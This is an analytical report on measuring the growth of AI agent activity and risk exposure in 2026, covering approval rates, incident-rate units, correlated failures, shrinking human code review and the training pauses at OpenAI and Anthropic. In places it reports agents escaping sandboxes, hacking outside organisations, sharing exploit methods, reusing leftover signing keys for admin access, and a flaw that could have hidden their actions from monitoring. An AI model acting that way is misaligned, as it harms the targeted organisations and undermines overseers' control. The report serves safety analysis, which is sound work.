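The best figures for 2026 come from another Perplexity product, Computer, a general agent that carries out whole tasks. It relies more on connections to other software than on clicking through websites, so its figures are only a rough guide to browser agents.

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared Computer with Perplexity's search assistant, Search, using nearly identical opening requests that the same users had sent to both. Computer worked autonomously for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The 26-minute figure appears to be a mean, so a few long sessions may have raised it. The figure also covers only tasks that people tried in both products.

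The study estimates that these tasks would take a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer. The 36 minutes seems to consist of Computer's 26 minutes and an assumed ten minutes of human oversight. The researchers found that oversight would have to take 24 times as long as they assumed before Computer lost its time advantage. That margin is wide on average, but a task that takes four hours to check would eliminate it.

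Published figures on how often browser agents run without approval are hard to find. The closest is in Yang's *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, a summary of the same research covering late February to late May 2026. Computer asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions, so about three quarters ran without an approval prompt. It paused for the user for any reason, including to ask a question, in 38% of sessions.

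People used Computer mostly for research and for producing documents and other files, which may involve nothing that needs permission, so the figure doesn't show that three quarters of users had turned approvals off. It can't be compared with the share of Claude Code sessions on full auto-approve either, because Claude Code's approval prompts also covered many routine steps.

Users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions and Search in 3.4%, although they had nearly 50 times as long to stop Computer. They were therefore far less likely to stop it in any given minute. Yang suggests that people largely trust Computer to finish, but they may instead have gone to do something else.

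How often people approve a browser agent's actions also depends on the product's design. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that ChatGPT Agent requests approval before sensitive operations, while Comet runs on its own once a user starts it. A low approval rate in Comet would therefore be weak evidence of how much its users trust it.

### Shopping in ChatGPT and Grok Bot

For shopping, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT, in September 2025 and scaled it back in March 2026, according to the article on Freedom Bunker. Purchases moved to retailers' own websites or their apps within ChatGPT. Several people involved told the trade publication Modern Retail that the feature hadn't increased sales.

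In the Comet data, people seem to have delegated searching for products more than buying them. Searching for products appeared in 6.4% of requests and summarising product information in 5.2%. Making a purchase was not among the ten most common tasks, so it appeared in at most 3.3% of requests.

The retreat from Instant Checkout is weak evidence about agents that shop unattended, because people may have preferred to pay on a website they knew. Someone who finds a coat through ChatGPT and buys it on the retailer's site has used AI to shop but has not had an agent make the purchase.

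Adobe found that US shopping sites received twice as many visits from AI services on Black Friday 2026 as a year earlier. Adobe counts people who click a link in a chatbot or AI browser, so these figures don't measure purchases by agents.

Grok Bot, which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI launched in August 2026, offers "AI teammates" that each have their own permanent cloud computer. The analytics firm Similarweb estimates that Grok Bot's daily users rose from fewer than 100,000 in early September to more than 600,000 by 26 October, although it has no free version.

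That is at least sixfold growth in under two months, but again from a small base. It also counts users rather than agent-hours.

The cost of running agents may limit further growth. On 1 November Musk replied to users who had complained about using up their weekly allowances days early, writing that Grok Bot had cost too much to run relative to its revenue. The complaints suggest that some users wanted to run agents for longer than the company could afford at its current prices.

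### What companies and developers report

Surveys cover more fields than any single product, but they usually measure whether people have agents, not what the agents do. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey with 1,719 responses, collected in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

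Most of the growth at large organisations came from those already trying agents. The share experimenting with or piloting agents fell from 43% to 33%, while the share not using them fell only from 30% to 27%.

Programming looks much less dominant in McKinsey's figures by business function than in Anthropic's. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents are scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. These are percentages of organisations, so a firm whose agents answer a few hundred staff questions a day counts the same as one whose agents write most of its code.

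Respondents may also disagree about what an agent is. About a fifth said they were scaling software coding agents, twice the share that said they were scaling agents in software engineering. Some may have been thinking of coding agents in their IT departments, and others may not have counted a coding tool as an agent when asked about business functions.

Adoption among programmers is close to its limit. ITWeb reports that JetBrains found 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. If the other 10% became weekly users, the number of weekly users in the surveyed group would rise by only about 11%, so most further growth in programmers' agent activity would have to come from people using agents more.

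### Having an agent and leaving it unattended

None of these adoption figures measures how often agents run without supervision. McKinsey defines agents by what they can do, as systems "capable of autonomously planning and executing multiple steps in a workflow", so a bank that requires an employee to approve every step could still report that it is scaling agents. Respondents may not know how closely their companies supervise agents, since more than two thirds of those who use AI in their own work were executives or senior managers.

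*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) surveyed practitioners responsible for 86 systems in production or pilot use, across 26 fields including finance, healthcare and retail, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. It concludes that organisations deliberately give up some capability to keep control.

Ten steps isn't necessarily a tight limit. Claude Code also averages about ten actions per prompt, and ten steps that each send a payment could do more damage than a hundred that read files. The survey counts each system once, however many steps it takes. If 68 of 100 systems took five steps per job, the other 32 took fifty, and all of them handled the same number of jobs, those 32 would take 82% of the steps.

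Pan and colleagues ran the survey from July to October 2025 and recruited largely through events and professional networks linked to the University of California, Berkeley, where several of them work. They warn against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have improved since then, and some of these teams may now allow longer runs.

These systems also mainly served people, and only about 8% served other software. But 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had agents that could work while the user did something else, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent can therefore run unattended for hours even if an employee checks its results afterward.

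Some of the most independent agents do simple work outside programming. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude rate the autonomy of groups of similar actions on a scale from 1 to 10. Monitoring email for urgent messages scored 7.5 and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6, while deploying bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8. A model needs little skill to send reminders, and its mistakes usually do little harm, so people have little reason to watch it.

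*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes more serious work, in a centre where analysts investigate possible cyberattacks. Utilisation of its agent rose from near zero in the first four weeks to 47.9% over the last four. In most of the 108 cases studied, an analyst started the investigation, waited, and then used or ignored the result. Analysts sent the agent a further message in only 17 cases. The agent mostly worked without guidance, but a person started each investigation and could reject its findings. In an adoption survey, this centre would give the same answer as a company that let the same agent close cases by itself.

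## How the measures combine into total exposure

Exposure is the number of chances that agents have to do something harmful, counted in sessions, actions or agent-hours. Two companies may run the same agent for the same number of hours, one with an employee approving its actions and the other with nobody watching. To count the hours that run without a person's approval, we can multiply three of the measures from earlier sections:

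unapproved agent-hours = users × agent-hours per user × share run without approval

### A worked example

All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Users | Agent-hours per user per day | Share run without approval | Unapproved agent-hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 million | 1 | 30% | 300,000 |
| Later | 5 million | 1.2 | 24% | 1.44 million |
| Change | × 5 | × 1.2 | × 0.8 | × 4.8 |

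Unapproved hours rose 4.8-fold even though the unapproved share fell by a fifth. Growth in users accounts for nearly all of the increase, because the rise in hours per user and the fall in the unapproved share almost cancel out. To keep unapproved hours at 300,000, the unapproved share would have had to fall to 5%.

The share in this formula must be a share of hours, but Anthropic's full auto-approve rate is a share of sessions. If 24% of sessions ran without approval and lasted three times as long as the others, they would make up 49% of all agent-hours, and the later total would be about 2.9 million instead of 1.44 million.

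Using the formula to calculate growth in total exposure requires all three factors for the same product and the same people at both dates. Published figures show that Codex users grew fivefold in five months, running time among the heaviest users at OpenAI rose by 88%, and full auto-approve in Claude Code rises from 20% of sessions to 40% as users gain experience. Multiplying these gives a 19-fold increase, but the result is meaningless because the first figure covers all Codex users, the second covers 1% of one company's staff over two months, and the third compares new and experienced users of a different product.

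### Matching a rate of misbehaviour to its unit

Expected incidents equal the amount of activity multiplied by the incident rate, and both must use the same unit. In an invented example, sessions grow fivefold, each session contains three times as many actions, and the incident rate per session halves.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1 million | 5 million | × 5 |
| Actions | 10 million | 150 million | × 15 |
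| Incidents per million sessions | 100 | 50 | ÷ 2 |
| Incidents per million actions | 10 | 1.7 | ÷ 6 |
| Total incidents | 100 | 250 | × 2.5 |

Incidents rose 2.5-fold, because sessions grew fivefold while the incident rate per session halved. The per-action figures give the same result, since actions grew 15-fold and the rate per action fell to a sixth. Each rate has to be combined with growth in the same unit. Combining session growth with the per-action rate would wrongly show a 17% fall in incidents, and combining action growth with the per-session rate would wrongly show a 7.5-fold rise.

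Published rates use different units. Anthropic reports irreversible actions as a share of actions, interruptions as a share of turns and auto-approval as a share of sessions. Safety tests often count runs. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three outside organisations, or one for every 47,000 runs. In August, the monitor on Anthropic's internal agents blocked one decision in 47,000. These two rates measure different things. A run can contain many decisions, and if each contained 100, the evaluation rate would be one organisation for every 4.7 million decisions. The monitor's rate also counts blocked actions, some of which may have been harmless, while the evaluation rate counts real intrusions.

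Some figures are counts without rates. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without knowing how many runs OpenAI reviewed, we can't tell whether such activity is common. The count will also tend to rise as the review continues, even if the agents' behaviour gets no worse.

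Rates of misbehaviour per session or per action in customers' ordinary use are hard to find, so nobody outside the companies can do this calculation for real deployments. The closest real example concerns mistakes in code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling its output with AI. They counted pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for colleagues to review) and reverts (which undo earlier changes). They estimate that, with AI use at its April 2026 level, each developer made 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts.

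The revert rate therefore fell slightly, which suggests a small improvement in the code, but the number of reverts grew, so whoever handles the failures would have more of them to deal with. Counting reverts also leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

### Does more exposure mean more harm?

Anthropic classed 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled as irreversible, or about 8,000 actions. Unless that share falls, the number of irreversible actions grows with the total, so exposure can still be a guide to harm even though most agent actions can't do much damage.

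The share of irreversible actions could instead rise as agents spread beyond programming. Suppose half of all actions are programming, and 0.2% of programming actions and 1.4% of other actions are irreversible. The overall share is then 0.8%. If programming fell to a quarter of all actions, the overall share would rise to 1.1%, even if the rate within each group stayed the same.

Irreversible actions are only a rough stand-in for harmful ones. An email confirming a meeting is irreversible and almost always harmless, while a reversible edit that removes a security check could expose customers' data for months before anyone noticed. Exposure also depends on whether anything could have stopped the action. Anthropic found that 80% of sampled actions came from agents with at least one visible safeguard, such as restricted permissions, but it didn't report how many of the irreversible actions were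 among the other 20%. If irreversibility and safeguards were unrelated, about 1,600 of the sampled actions would have been both irreversible and without a visible safeguard, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to all 8,000 irreversible actions.

Weighting each action by its severity would be better in principle, but adding up Anthropic's risk scores would give a total with no clear meaning. Claude rated groups of actions for risk from 1 to 10, as well as for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 1.7, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4 and moving reactive chemicals in laboratories 4.8. Anthropic treats these scores as a way to compare actions rather than as precise measurements, so a score of 4.8 doesn't mean almost three times the expected harm of 1.7.

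Agent-hours fall when models get faster, even if the agents take the same actions and have the same number of chances to make a mistake. This is a good reason to count actions as well. A person watching a faster agent would also have less time to notice a problem and step in.

Counting actions has a weakness too, because the risk of each action can depend on how long the agent keeps going. OpenAI describes a model that can work towards a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside it. If each attempt to get out has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes 50 independent attempts gets out 39% of the time. If the model learns from its failures, the chance is higher still. A rate of misbehaviour measured on short sessions may therefore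 be too low for long ones, even after adjusting for the number of actions.

### When agents fail together

Total exposure can predict the average number of incidents but not how bad the worst day could be. If 10,000 agents each have a one in 10,000 chance of causing an incident on any given day, the average is one incident a day, whether the agents fail independently or all fail together on rare days.

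| | Agents fail independently | All agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average incidents per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident on a given day | 63% | 0.01% |
| Incidents on a day when something goes wrong | Usually 1 or 2 | 10,000 |

If the agents all failed together, they would fail about once every 27 years on average. The company could go years without an incident and conclude that its agents were safe. Real agents fall somewhere between failing independently and failing together, but many of them run on the same model, so a flaw in that model can affect all of those at once.

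The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during tests of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of this behaviour. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment. Every copy of a model trained this way would have the same tendency.

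The agents also helped one another. After some of them found ways to reach the internet, they shared the methods on a message board, which OpenAI says gave additional agents the information they needed to exploit its systems. Agents didn't have to run at the same time to help each other. In another test, Axios reports, a model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator login. Because one agent's success made the next agent's success more likely, multiplying the number of agents by a fixed rate doesn't account for this effect.

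Agents can also rely on the same weak safeguard. The Straits Times reported that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

Central control can make it easier to stop a shared failure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" at OpenAI that can cut off further model output to research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop command, but someone still has to decide to give that command. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a serious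 violation within another 30 minutes. In that hour, 1,000 agents taking 45 actions each would take 45,000 actions.

Companies could make exposure figures more useful by also publishing the largest number of agents that run at once on the same model with the same monitor. Anthropic's count of about 30,000 agents on its main internal platform is close to this measure, but it doesn't show how many of them used the same model.

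### What could keep agent activity growing

Falling prices let people run more agents on the same budget. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the average price US businesses paid for tokens fell 41% between March and early September. At the lower price, the same money buys 1.7 times as many tokens.

Activity per person can also keep growing after the number of users levels off. He et al. found that developers' output was about 1.5 times as high three months after they started using AI tools as it had been before, and twice as high after nine months. Average spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

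The study couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of new model releases, so better models may explain some of these gains. The company also put no limit on AI spending. He and colleagues' more cautious estimate of the gain in output is 1.46-fold. But if practice accounts for even part of the increase, the millions of people who started using agents in 2026 will probably run them more in 2027.

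As users' trust grew, they would run agents for more hours and approve a smaller share of their work, although auto mode already lets many beginners skip most approvals. Anthropic argues that people give current models less autonomy than the models can handle. If so, growth could also continue without better models, but the evidence for this "deployment overhang" is weak.

### Costs and human review

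Agents can still be expensive to run when tokens get cheaper. In He and colleagues' study, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold, so the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. Some companies have begun to economise. Roytburg reports that Amazon and Meta dropped their leaderboards of AI use in May, and that the heaviest-spending 1% of businesses on Ramp's platform cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

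Like the flat spending in August and September, this does not necessarily mean fewer actions. But agents running on the cheaper models that many companies now prefer might make more mistakes.

Safety measures also add to the cost. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its own training, testing and internal use adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers. If OpenAI extended the monitoring to customers and passed on the full cost, the price increase would offset less than half of the fall in token prices since March.

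People's capacity to check agents' work may be a tighter limit. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold between early 2025 and April 2026, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The table scales these figures to 100 pull requests in early 2025, assuming the review shares cover the same period.

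| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 | × 1.7 |
| Reviewed it without a comment | 50 | 146 | × 2.9 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 | × 9 |
| Total | 100 | 310 | × 3.1 |

Reviewers did more work, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI tools did much of the checking, and the share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance, but the company still accepted most of what its developers submitted.

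Limited review capacity can therefore lead to slower growth or less review, and at this company it led mostly to less review. That is worse for exposure, because activity keeps growing while people check a smaller share of it. This is only one company, and it had publicly committed to doubling its output, so it may not be typical, but there is similar evidence from public code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people the paper classed as "fleet operators", the rate was below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before agents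 were in use, so much of the difference comes from who these people are. Their later drop of at least 20 points is better evidence that review declines as automation increases.

Some companies have deliberately removed human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Under that rule, reviewers' time doesn't limit how much code agents can produce. Companies in regulated fields may be unable to adopt such a rule, so review could limit growth there more than in software.

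### The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. Most of these pauses affected the training and testing of new models and did little to limit customers' use of existing ones.

In August, OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products continued.

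OpenAI began a stricter pause on 20 September, after a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and "internal inference" (running the models inside the company) resumed on 1 October. The pause therefore directly reduced agent activity at OpenAI.

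On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no safety incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the delay doesn't affect the availability of current models.

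The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Resumed on 1 October | Pretraining of the next model due to start in January |
| Testing and internal use | Resumed on 1 October, with training environments cut off from the live internet | Temporarily suspended some tests with internet access |
| Customers' use | New models released in November | Current models still available |

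The entries on OpenAI's new models and Anthropic's tests come from Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, less than seven weeks after training resumed.

Delays of this length would have only a modest effect on customers' agent activity. If activity grew fivefold every five months, as the number of Codex users did in early 2026, and all of this growth depended on new models, a six-week delay would leave activity about 36% lower on any given date. The real effect is probably much smaller, because people can keep adopting existing products and using them more while they wait. The pauses could do more to reduce harm by lowering the rate of misbehaviour, since both companies used the time to improve their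 safeguards.

Longer restrictions are possible. Exame, citing interviews by Axios, reports that staff at both companies have discussed keeping future models in-house or halting training of even more advanced ones, but neither company has announced such a decision for its whole next generation. If they kept their strongest models in-house, customers' agent activity could continue to grow on weaker models, while the most capable agents would run only on the companies' own systems. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model in-house doesn't eliminate the risks. Mathur reports that Amodei wants regulators to be able to block internal use as well as commercial releases when the risks are unacceptable. That power could limit which models run, but it wouldn't by itself cap the number of agents running on the allowed models.
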